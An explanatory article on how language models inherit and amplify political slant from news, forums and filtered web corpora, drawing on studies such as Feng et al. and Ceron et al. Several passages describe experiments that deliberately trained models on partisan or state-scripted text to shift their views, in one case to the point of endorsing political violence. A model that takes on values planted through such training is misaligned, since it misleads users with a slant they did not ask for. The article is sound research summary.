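# How AI models inherit bias from one-sided news, forums, reviews and images

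## How a model learns the slant of its sources

Language models and image generators learn from published material such as news articles, forum threads, product reviews, encyclopedia entries and captioned photographs. This material represents humanity poorly because some people publish constantly and most hardly at all, governments and editors control part of what appears, and the companies and institutes that assemble training collections discard most of what they gather. When the remaining material leans one way on a question, a model trained on it often does too.

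The word "bias" covers several different things, so narrower terms are useful. *Skew* is a difference between what a source contains and the population, opinion or reality that people take it to represent. *Inheritance* means a model's output leans the same way as its sources because the model learned from them. *Amplification* means the output leans further that way than the data did. A *corpus* is a collection of texts or images used for training.

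Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, cite research from 2017, before today's chatbots, on word embeddings. These are lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from the words that appear near it. Embeddings computed from large bodies of text reproduced the implicit associations that psychologists measure in people.

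### Three points of entry

A language model first learns from human-made material in pretraining. Developers give the model the beginning of a document and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it gives a higher probability to the token, a word or piece of a word, that came next. The result is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it as a predictive model of its corpus. It can continue a news story or a forum quarrel, but developers have not yet trained it to be helpful.

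Few companies publish their training corpora, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources in the pretraining mix for the institute's Olmo 3 models, a total of about 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. By volume, a slant in ordinary web pages therefore matters far more than a slant in Wikipedia.

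Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 was trained first on example dialogues, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by trial and error with rewards for good answers. People's views enter through the examples and the judgments of which answer is better, although other models now write much of this material. Post-training also starts from a model that already has leanings from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models, which score answers in place of human raters, differed in their values depending on which base model they were built from, even when they were trained on identical preference data.

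The last way a slant can enter is through retrieval. Many assistants search the web or a document store while they answer, and the software puts the pages it finds into the prompt before the user's question. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so a slant in those pages lasts for one answer. It can also conflict with any slant the model learned in training.

### Why prediction copies proportions

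Suppose a corpus contains many texts about a planned rail line, and 80% of them support it. At the point where a text commits itself, the model gives probability *q* to support and 1 − *q* to opposition. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the text really said. Over the whole corpus the average penalty, or expected loss, is

−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)

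A model that splits its probability evenly, with *q* = 0.5, has a loss of about 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). At *q* = 0.8 the loss falls to about 0.50. At *q* = 0.95 it rises again to about 0.64, because the model gives too little probability to the 20% of texts that oppose the line. Setting the derivative of the loss, −0.8/*q* + 0.2/(1 − *q*), to zero gives *q* = 0.8 exactly. The same calculation works for any other split, so the model with the lowest loss is the one that reproduces the proportions of the corpus. The loss does not measure whether the rail line is a good idea or how many people want it.

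That is the ideal case, but real models have limited capacity and data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested how closely small models match the ideal. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that came with both right and wrong solutions. In one condition, right and wrong solutions were equally common, and every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. A model with 86 million parameters gave the right solution 48.8% of the probability, or 49.3% after a correction for length, which is close to the even split in the training data.

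In a related test, Krestnikov made the false rule more common. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false version the higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 80%, that rose to 90%. These figures count how often the false version ranked higher and don't directly measure how the model divided the probability. A model that copied the 60/40 split exactly would rank the false version first in every pair, so the 72% figure suggests that the model copied the split only roughly.

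Wrong solutions with no common pattern did worse. Against them, the right solution held 59% of the probability at the same model size, even though right and wrong solutions were still equally frequent. This result is less reassuring for slanted sources, because a slant is a consistent pattern. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and a false rule in algebra is very different from a newspaper's line on immigration.

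Larger pretrained models behave similarly when researchers train them further on two conflicting versions of a fact. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), GPT-2 XL gave the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. Three other models, with up to 4 billion parameters, also gave them nearly equal probabilities.

### The prompt picks a voice

The 80% in the rail example is an average over every kind of writer in the corpus. Suppose three-quarters of the texts come from business papers, which support the line 95% of the time, and one-quarter from residents' newsletters, which support it 35% of the time, for an average of 80%. The overall mix matters most when a prompt gives no sign of who is writing, because the model's continuations should then support the line at a rate near that average. If the prompt reads like the opening of a residents' newsletter, the rate should be near 35%,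 since other newsletters are the best guide to a newsletter's next sentence.

In Marks and colleagues' theory of assistants, a base model is somewhat like an author who has to model many characters, which they call personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues that, on this view, the assistant is a patchwork of fragments from many speakers in the corpus and inherits whatever values those fragments contain.

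If that is right, counting opinions across a whole corpus could give a misleading picture of an assistant, because its voice may draw more on some kinds of writer than on others. The theory's proponents say they are unsure how complete it is. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter summary, adds that longer and more intensive post-training might make future systems less persona-like.

### Choosing the likely answer

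A model that copied its corpus perfectly would repeat the slant without increasing it. The slant can increase afterwards, when software turns the model's probabilities into an answer. The main setting at this step is temperature, written *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that the learned distribution stays the same at *T* = 1. When *T* is below 1, the likely options gain probability at the expense of the unlikely ones.

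Suppose a model has learned a 70/30 split. At a temperature (*T*) of 0.5, each probability is squared, so 0.7 becomes 0.49 and 0.3 becomes 0.09, and after rescaling the split is about 84/16. As *T* approaches zero, the split approaches 100/0. At *T* = 0 the software always picks the most likely option, so everyone who asks the same question gets the majority's answer. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) makes the general point that temperature changes how the system explores the distribution but does not change the model's knowledge.

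Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of options whose combined probability passes a threshold. It reduces rare views more severely and can remove them entirely. With a threshold of 0.9, a 92/8 split becomes 100/0 at any temperature that leaves the leading option above 90%. Image generators have a setting with a related effect, called guidance, which makes pictures match the prompt more closely but also makes them less varied.

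Measurements mostly agree with the arithmetic. *B-score* (2025) reports a test of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that tends to answer 7 when asked for a random digit. At temperature 0, the model gave its most likely answer every time. At 1.5, the answers varied more, but 7 still came up about 40% of the time, compared with the 10% expected if all ten digits were equally likely. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that the measured political lean of the four largest models in the study fell steadily as temperature rose from 0 to 2. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used language models in place of survey respondents and found that low temperatures reduced the answers to several questions to a single option.

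The effect can be small. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) includes a check on Qwen, a Chinese open model, in which always taking the most likely token raised the female share of the outputs only from 0.786 to 0.817. The reasoning in the 70/30 example would have predicted a rise to 1. The difference is probably because 0.786 is an average over many prompts. If the model already gives the same gender almost every time for most of those prompts, taking the most likely option changes little. The 70/30 example describes a single choice in a text, so it doesn't predict how a model's overall average will change.

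By contrast, *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of stereotypes in Nepali culture, found that average agreement with biased statements rose from 0.36 to 0.43 as temperature went from 0 to 1. The results are probably compatible, because a low temperature makes the model's likeliest answer even more likely, and that answer can be the unbiased one. If the model is more likely to disagree with most of the statements, it will agree with them less often at a low temperature and more often at a higher one.

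### How the sources become skewed

Skew in a corpus has three separate causes, and the remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Training text is slanted partly because some groups publish more than others. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that younger men produce a disproportionate share of training text. People who post reviews also differ from customers who don't. If a government bars local media by law from criticising it, that criticism never becomes text, and no later step can recover it.

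Platforms' rankings, recommendations and votes then determine which texts people read, link to and copy. Some corpus builders have also used Reddit votes directly to choose pages. When Ettinger and colleagues searched 38.7 billion web documents for exact duplicates, they found that 67% were surplus copies. Many of those came from repeated crawls of the same site, so the figure doesn't measure popularity. Still, a widely copied text counts many times in a corpus unless someone removes the copies.

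The people who build the dataset make the last cut, and it is a large one. The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion web documents. They filtered out 84.6% of them for spam, adult content, odd formatting or being in a language other than English, then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. A small classifier, trained to tell ordinary web text from four sets of good examples, then scored every page for quality. The good examples were mostly conversations with chatbots and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, so in effect a page scores well when it reads like a helpful answer.

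These scores determine how often a page appears in the training data. One illustrative curve in the Olmo 3 report removes the bottom 40% of pages and includes each of the top 5% seven times. The team also shifted the balance of topics towards science, mathematics and software, because small trial models did better on tests with that mix. Such a filter can change the proportion of texts that support a rail line, even if nobody involved has an opinion about rail lines.

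A page's style can affect its score on quality filters. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. They ran both versions through three widely used filters for "educational" text, and all three gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. On the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a popular open dataset, the mean rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5. At the usual threshold, between 5% and 7% of the rewritten pages passed although their originals had not. They concede that the automatic rewriting may have changed some content, so the figures are approximate.

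Favouring one writing style creates a social bias if some groups write that way more than others. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2022 research that found that filters trained on Wikipedia and on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

### Three baselines

Whether a model has enlarged a slant depends on the *baseline*, which is what its output is compared with. In the rail line example, suppose 60% of the country's adults support the line, but 80% of the texts in the corpus do. The corpus is then skewed by 20 percentage points before any model exists. Suppose also that two models are each asked many times for an opinion piece about the line, without being told which side to take. One writes in favour 90% of the time and the other 70%.

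| Baseline | Support in the baseline | Gap for the 90% model | Gap for the 70% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 80% | +10 points | −10 points |
| Real world (the country's adults) | 60% | +30 points | +10 points |
| Norm (equal treatment of both sides) | 50% | +40 points | +20 points |

The 90% model has amplified the slant of its data, while the 70% model has reduced it, though its answers still favor the line more than the public does. A critic comparing the 70% model with the public and a defender comparing it with its data could both quote correct figures without noticing that they were answering different questions.

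Amplification in the strict sense is measured against the training data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates it by taking the gap between two groups in the model's output and subtracting the gap between them in the data. A result above zero means that the model enlarged the gap, near zero that it copied it, and below zero that it shrank it. The paper applies this measure to the automatic marking of school science answers written by English learners and by other pupils.

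It also shows how amplification can begin in training, before anyone adjusts the temperature. Training minimises the average error, so each group influences the parameters in proportion to its size. High-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of all answers. A model can get a low average error by learning to recognise good answers in the majority's phrasing, but it then scores good answers in other phrasing too low.

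Published claims about bias often switch between baselines. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that models amplify human bias rather than just reflect it, since studies typically find stronger effects in models than in both the training data and the people who produced it. But these are separate comparisons, and a model that shows a stronger bias than laboratory volunteers may still faithfully copy a corpus that was more biased than the volunteers. The commentary's better argument is that inheritance cannot explain biases with no plausible source in the data, such as a preference for text written by language models or biases towards groups that experimenters had just invented.

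Equal treatment is the most contested baseline, because somebody has to decide which sides deserve it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) does not adopt it as a target, noting that equal room for every opinion would include defenses of Nazism. The paper also uses the term *stance* for a model's consistent support for or opposition to a policy, because many readers take "bias" to mean something that should be corrected.

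### Four kinds of evidence

To show that a model inherited a bias, a researcher has to connect a slant in its output to a slant in its sources and rule out other causes. The simplest evidence is that the slanted material is in the training data. Anyone can search for it if the corpus is open. For a closed model, researchers can supply the first half of a distinctive phrase and see whether the model completes it. A correct completion suggests that the phrase was in the training text. Presence alone is weak evidence of inheritance, since a model may train on a text without any measurable effect on its answers.

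Ceron and colleagues compared stances in training documents with stances in models' answers on eight policy issues and found an average correlation of 0.88. They say this does not establish cause. The pretraining corpora they examined also correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never trained on almost as well as its own.

Researchers can test whether slanted data causes slanted answers by changing a model's training data and observing its output. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model further on news that the Chinese state had scripted, and its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. This may overstate the effect in commercial models, because their developers don't add one block of slanted text at the very end of training. As the same team cautions in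 Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, recently added documents influence a model more than older ones.

Finally, the pattern should appear in the systems people use, but too many things vary at once there to isolate the cause easily. A company's home region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policy, and *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* acknowledges that outsiders can hardly separate these factors. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* examines a case where the difference matters a great deal. Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a Chinese chatbot's silence may be due entirely to those rules rather than to its training data.

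Waight and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking the same American chatbots the same questions in Chinese and in English, which holds the company constant. The language still varies, and Chinese text free of official influence may be more favourable to China than English text is. They accept that the results of each study alone could have other explanations, and base their argument on how well the findings of all the studies fit together.

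## One model trained on left-leaning and right-leaning news

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether slanted text causes a slanted model. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, they trained copies of the same models on either left-leaning or right-leaning American news and Reddit posts and compared the results. They worked mainly with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two models from 2019 with about 125 million parameters each. Today's assistants are far larger and have gone through post-training, so the study's numbers are out of date, but researchers still use its design.

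### Placing a model on the compass

The team measured political leaning with the political compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed." Respondents choose one of four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and weighted sums of the answers give two scores between −10 and 10. The economic score runs from left to right, and the social score from libertarian to authoritarian.

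Neither model could answer a questionnaire directly, so Feng and colleagues used a different method for each. RoBERTa was trained to predict hidden words, so they gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement." They added up the probability of words like "agree" and "endorse" among its ten most probable words, did the same for words like "oppose", and took the larger total as the answer. A lead of more than 0.3 counted as strong agreement or disagreement. GPT-2 wrote several replies to each statement, and a second model classified whether they agreed with it. When graduate students checked 110 replies, they found that 80 clearly agreed or disagreed, and that the second model had classified about 97% of those correctly. Other replies missed the point, such as one in which GPT-2 wrote about women entrepreneurs in response to the statement that a mother's first duty is to be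 a homemaker.

Before any extra training, the models in the study covered all four quarters of the political compass. Models in the BERT family, which includes RoBERTa, were more socially conservative than GPT models. Feng and colleagues suspect the training text caused this difference, since early models learned heavily from a collection of books and later ones from the web, where writing tends to be more liberal. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't confirm that explanation.

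### Left, centre and right copies

The controlled part of the study used continued pretraining, in which a finished model is trained further on a chosen corpus with the same prediction task. Feng and colleagues built six corpora of similar size. Three contained news articles, which they sorted into left, centre and right using outlet ratings from the company AllSides. The other three contained Reddit posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political forums. They also removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful, because they wanted to study the effect of partisan text that wasn't hate speech.

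Left-leaning corpora generally moved the models left and towards the libertarian end, and right-leaning corpora moved them the other way. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, the Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while the news corpora changed its social score by 0.64 and its economic score by 0.90.

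Feng and colleagues conclude that social media has more influence on a model's social values and news has more influence on its economic values. The averages are a questionable basis for this conclusion. The left-leaning Reddit corpus alone produced a shift of 6.00 points, so the average across three corpora would be 2.00 even if the other two had changed nothing. An average of 1.60 makes sense if shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. In that case, it reflects the net direction of the Reddit text's influence but is a poor measure of its strength.

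The team also tried to make RoBERTa more extreme by training it on more partisan text and with more passes through that text. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed but didn't get close to either end of the scale.

### Before and after Trump

Feng and colleagues then split each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day of Donald Trump's first inauguration, and trained separate copies on the earlier and later parts. In most cases the copy trained on later text ended up further from the centre. There were exceptions on the economic axis, where RoBERTa ended up further left after training on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than on the earlier ones, and GPT-2 showed a similar shift with right-leaning news. The team guessed that the models had picked up anti-establishment views about the economy that had spread on the American right.

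The later Reddit corpora were also bigger. The left-leaning one had about 558,000 posts from after the inauguration and 238,000 from before it, so some of the extra movement could come from extra training. Training RoBERTa on more data didn't make it more extreme, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, a separate study from 2026, provides evidence that partisan media did change. It used five language models to label 10,000 episodes of news programmes and found that MSNBC and CNN became markedly more liberal after the 2016 election and more moderate after the 2020 election, while Fox News became more conservative after both.

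### From opinions to moderation

Feng and colleagues tested whether a model's questionnaire score has practical consequences. They trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan copies to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for all five. On one of the two hate-speech test sets, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless posts) ranged only from 88.3% to 88.8%.

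Overall accuracy varied more on misinformation. The original model scored 88.8%. The copies trained on left-leaning text scored 88.6% (news) and 87.8% (Reddit posts), and those trained on right-leaning text scored 86.5% (news) and 86.0% (Reddit posts). Breaking down the results by the target of the hate speech or the source of the news shows the differences between the copies more clearly.

| Score (%) on | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
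|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech about Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Hate speech about LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Hate speech about white people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Hate speech about men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| Misinformation from CNN | 87.6 | 84.9 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| Misinformation from Fox News | 93.1 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 92.0 |

Feng and colleagues see a partisan pattern in these results, with left-leaning copies better at detecting hate against minorities and right-leaning copies better at detecting hate against dominant groups. The figures for men don't fit this pattern well, because the right-leaning Reddit copy was the worst of all at detecting hate against them.

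The results also don't show that the right-leaning copies missed more hate against minorities. The right-leaning Reddit copy caught 87.4% of the hateful posts about Black people, while the left-leaning news copy caught 84.7%. The Reddit copy scored lower because it raised more false alarms. Only 76.4% of the posts it flagged were hateful, compared with 82.4% for the left-leaning copy. Results for posts about Muslims and LGBTQ+ people show the same tradeoff between catching hate and avoiding false alarms. The clearest drop in detection was for hate aimed at Christians, of which both left-leaning copies caught 74.1%, compared with 81.7% for the right-leaning news copy.

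On misinformation, copies tended to be stricter with the other side's outlets. The right-leaning news copy caught 84.5% of the false items from CNN, and the left-leaning one caught 81.0%. For Fox News, the left-leaning copy caught 90.9% and the right-leaning one 88.6%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 84 false items from CNN and 44 from Fox, so the differences would be three items and one item. The gap was bigger for the right-wing site Breitbart, but it depended on which left-leaning copy was tested. The one trained on news caught 95.7% of Breitbart's false items, while the one trained on Reddit caught only 69.6%, fewer than either right-leaning copy. The study shows that partisan training can change who is affected by a classifier's errors, but it is weaker evidence that a model's leaning predicts which side's misinformation it will miss.

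### What opinion writing teaches besides claims

A model can pick up a slant from articles that contain no false statements, because it learns to predict every word and so absorbs an outlet's vocabulary and habits along with its facts. Americans who support a tax on inheritances usually call it the "estate tax", while many opponents call it the "death tax". Ceron and colleagues use such terms to help sort documents by political slant, and count "corporate welfare" and "pro-choice" as left-leaning.

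Framing is the choice of what a story is about. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) describes how outlets can report the same event but emphasize different values, priorities and causes. One newspaper might treat a new rail line as a question of public spending, and another as a question of who can get to work. A model trained on the first newspaper would learn to predict a discussion of costs after any mention of the line, even if the newspaper never opposed it.

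The choice of which stories to run has a similar effect. In the eight days before the 2016 election, the *New York Times* ran ten front-page articles on Hillary Clinton's use of a private email server. Even if all ten were accurate, a model trained on them would learn a strong association between Clinton and the server. The choice of quotes adds to this effect. A reporter who quotes three shopkeepers against the rail line and one commuter in favour gives the model three times as many examples of opposition as of support, without expressing a view.

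Outlets also differ in whether they mostly praise their own side or attack the other. According to the television study, MSNBC and CNN criticised Republican positions more than they affirmed Democratic ones, while Fox News reinforced Republican views far more than it attacked Democratic ones. A model trained on CNN might therefore learn more about the case against Republicans than about the reasons people support Democratic policies. A questionnaire that records only agreement or disagreement would miss much of this difference.

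Feng and colleagues trained on whole articles and posts, so their results can't show how much of the political shift came from the claims in those texts and how much from other features, such as wording. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests wording and assumptions separately in prompts to models that are already trained. One test swaps politically loaded terms but keeps the question the same, and another builds a political assumption into the question. The paper acknowledges that the second test is harder to interpret, because a model may simply be engaging with the assumption. A similar training experiment would need two corpora with the same facts but different wording.

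### Models on a media diet

If a model absorbs an outlet's slant, its answers might resemble those of the outlet's audience. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*. They used BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, because it had trained only on Wikipedia and books, so any knowledge of the news had to come from the articles they gave it. They trained each copy of BERT on a week of coronavirus coverage from a single outlet, which was CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or the public radio network NPR. Each week's coverage averaged 384 articles.

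Each copy then filled in blanks in sentences based on survey questions, such as whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". To score an answer, the researchers added up the copy's probabilities for the word and its synonyms. They then divided the total by the original BERT's probability for the word, so the score mostly reflects the effect of training on the news.

The Pew Research Center had asked US adults the same questions in surveys between March and June 2020, along with their main source of news. The scores had a correlation of 0.458 with the share of each audience that chose each answer, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the survey results. The correlation was 0.274 for BERT without any news training and 0.237 for a much simpler model trained on the same news. Some of the 0.458 correlation may come from answers that were popular with every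 audience, which a model could predict without learning any outlet's slant.

The method did much worse on consumer confidence, with an overall correlation of 0.104. It did best on the questions about how the country's economy had changed (0.376). The correlation was negative for questions about how people's own finances had changed, which is not surprising, because people can know whether they have become poorer without following the news.

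Chu and colleagues say they did not measure whether the news caused its audiences' opinions. Audiences differ in many ways besides the news they follow, and people often choose an outlet because they already agree with it. The copies of the model differed only in the news they were trained on, so the news must explain the differences between them.

### A questionnaire that moves too easily

The political compass test is the weakest part of the 2023 experiment. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) gave two models the same statements with ten introductions that were worded slightly differently but meant the same thing, and the models' positions changed substantially. Much of the instability came from a limited number of statements. Feng and colleagues had tried seven prompts and several paraphrasing tools, and called the models' opinions "moderately stable".

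*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) casts more doubt on the test. The researchers trained copies of four newer models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 3, on political or neutral text for four kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions. If the test measures political views, training on neutral text should not change the scores. Across both axes and all four models, scores changed significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons after training on neutral text, and in 24 of 32 after training on political text.

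A changed score alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has inherited bias. Kamal and colleagues counted whether scores changed, but the 2023 study's argument depends on the direction of the change. Random effects of training would not regularly move copies trained on left-leaning text to the left and copies trained on right-leaning text to the right. The political datasets in the 2025 study also weren't chosen to represent one side, so there was less reason to expect a consistent direction.

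The size of the shifts is harder to defend. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed the test's hidden scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, so each one can change the score a lot. Random answers give scores with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. RoBERTa did not answer at random, but compared with those figures, the average shifts from news, both under one point, are small, and only the 6.00-point shift from left-leaning Reddit posts clearly stands out. The reconstruction also shows that a score near zero doesn't prove that a model is moderate, because when the options are shuffled, a model that guesses or always picks the first option ends up in the centre too.

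Defenders of the test point out that different questionnaires usually show a model leaning in the same direction. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this argument to justify the compass as a consistent way to compare many models, while accepting that forced choices don't capture open-ended reasoning. The argument supports findings about direction, but it doesn't answer Kamal and colleagues, who found the same problem in a second questionnaire, 8 Values. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) replaces the short list of statements with thousands of real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, so the results depend much less on the wording of any one question or the taste of whoever wrote the questionnaire.

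### Ordinary exposure and newer models

Another objection, which also applies to the experiment by Waight and colleagues with Chinese news, is that no company ends training with a block of one-sided text. The left-leaning Reddit corpus contained about 35 million tokens, tiny by commercial standards, but all of it leaned the same way and the model could pass through it up to 20 times. Commercial training data mixes left-wing and right-wing text with recipes and software manuals, and researchers can measure the proportions only where the data is open. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far ordinary training moves a model. It still provides some evidence about direction, since both sides' copies received a similar amount of training and moved apart.

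Later studies make it less likely that the effect was limited to small, old models. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) trained copies of Llama-2-7B on partisan answers about a single topic. A copy trained on right-leaning answers about guns gave right-leaning answers on the economy 55% of the time, compared with under 1% for a copy trained on left-leaning answers about guns. The slant carried over less to gender, where the right-trained copy still gave left-leaning answers 52% of the time.

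Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found that bias spread similarly across topics in GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model. They trained it on left- or right-leaning questions and answers about economics that were factually defensible and passed moderation checks. Its answers shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste, while its accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point. The effect also appeared in Gemma 3 and persisted when they mixed the partisan examples with generic data, which partly answers the objection about undiluted training.

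Graham and colleagues also compared training the model on examples with showing it the same examples in a prompt. Both methods shifted the model in the same direction, but training shifted it further, in some cases as far as endorsing political violence. They call this amplification, but they measure it against the prompted model rather than the training data.

The closest recent counterpart to the 2023 experiment is *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), which uses debates instead of questionnaire scores. The researchers had models debate simulated users over five turns and recorded how often the models accepted or built on a user's argument. Models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. The researchers then trained copies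 of the models on 52,304 matching articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. Training on different political corpora could largely erase the gap in receptiveness or even reverse it.

Matching the articles by subject removes one weakness of the 2023 corpora, in which left-wing and right-wing outlets could differ in both what they covered and how. A language model wrote one encyclopedia and volunteers wrote the other, so the two still differ in style as well as politics. Elbouanani and colleagues tested encyclopedia articles rather than opinion columns.

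## Political slant counted in open training data

Unlike the partisan corpora in the 2023 experiment, ordinary training corpora are not built to lean one way, so the only way to find out whether they do is to count. Ceron and colleagues first did this in 2025 for the data behind Olmo 2. They have since revised the study to cover the corpora behind Olmo 3, Falcon 2 (from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) and Pythia (a set of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI).

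### Sampling and sorting the documents

The classifier took about a day to process 100,000 documents on one large graphics processor. At that speed, the 9.7 billion web documents left in the Olmo 3 pool after filtering would take about 266 years, so the team used reservoir sampling to draw random samples. This method keeps the first *N* documents, then adds each later document with probability *N*/*k*, where *k* is its position in the sequence. Each added document replaces a randomly chosen one already in the sample. This gives every document the same chance of selection without requiring a count beforehand.

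The first version of the study drew 299,915 English documents from Olmo 2's main corpus. With a sample that large, chance would move a share of 5% by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but mistakes in labelling matter much more.

In the revised version, two open language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled the documents. Their instructions were to consider a document's vocabulary, policy positions and omissions, and then call it left, right or neutral. The prompt equated left with Democratic or progressive views and right with Republican or conservative ones, so even a British or Indian page had to fit American categories. The neutral label included balanced political writing, but most neutral documents were nonpolitical, such as Python code, arithmetic and casual conversation.

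About 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, compared with 2.5% of the post-training documents. In the pretraining corpora, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. In the two post-training sets, the ratios were about 6.3 and 4.5 to one. A short comment and a long essay count equally in these figures, although the essay gives a model more tokens to learn from.

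### What the classifier misses

To measure the errors, Ceron and colleagues compared the models' labels with human judgments of 2,923 American news articles. Two annotators with postgraduate degrees in subjects such as political science had rated each article, and a third person settled disagreements. Qwen correctly labelled 73% of the right-leaning articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones, and Gemma's results were similar. Qwen labelled most of the articles it got wrong as neutral. If it made the same mistakes in the training corpora, the true ratio of left to right is higher than reported.

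The size of the correction is hard to work out. Qwen also gave a left or right label to about 10% of the neutral news articles. At that rate on ordinary web pages, it would have flagged roughly a tenth of every corpus, far more than 5.4%. A recipe is presumably easier to recognise as unpolitical than a balanced report on Congress, so the error rates from news don't apply to the web.

The team did a second count by web address, searching the corpora for 94 news outlets drawn from the annotated articles. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.34% of the documents in RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind Falcon 2, and right-leaning outlets supplied 0.22%, a ratio of about six to one. But 74 of the 94 outlets leaned left, so the choice of outlets accounts for some of that gap. The list also leaves out blogs, which are a large source of right-leaning text.

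The left-leaning and right-leaning documents differ in the kind of writing as well as the amount. In the first version of the study, blogs among the 25 biggest sources supplied 17% of the right-leaning documents in Olmo 2's main corpus and 12% of the left-leaning ones. News outlets supplied 7% of the right-leaning documents and 11% of the left-leaning ones. The contrast was sharper in the smaller, more strictly filtered corpus used to finish pretraining, where news outlets supplied 1% of the right-leaning documents and 14% of the left-leaning ones. The prominent right-leaning sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, while *The Guardian* and HuffPost led on the left.

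Documents on some topics also lean the opposite way from the sample as a whole. The largest cluster of gun-control documents in the Olmo 2 sample contained 234 right-leaning and 98 left-leaning documents. For British politics, the figures were 155 right-leaning and 626 left-leaning.

### Environmental protection, from documents to answers

A label of left or right is too coarse to compare with what a model says about a policy. Ceron and colleagues therefore had a classifier go through the slanted documents again and record whether each one supported or opposed eight policies. The stance of a corpus on a policy is

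(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

where *S* is the number of supporting documents and *O* the number of opposing ones. The score runs from −1, if every document with a view is opposed, to +1, if every one is in favour. In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it. The difference is 622 and the total 1,056, so the score is +0.59. The same calculation gives the other scores below, including those for the Pile, the corpus behind Pythia.

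| Policy | RefinedWeb: support | RefinedWeb: oppose | RefinedWeb score | Pile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | +0.59 | +0.54 |
| Liberal society | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 | +0.51 |
| Expanded social welfare state | 658 | 310 | +0.36 | +0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
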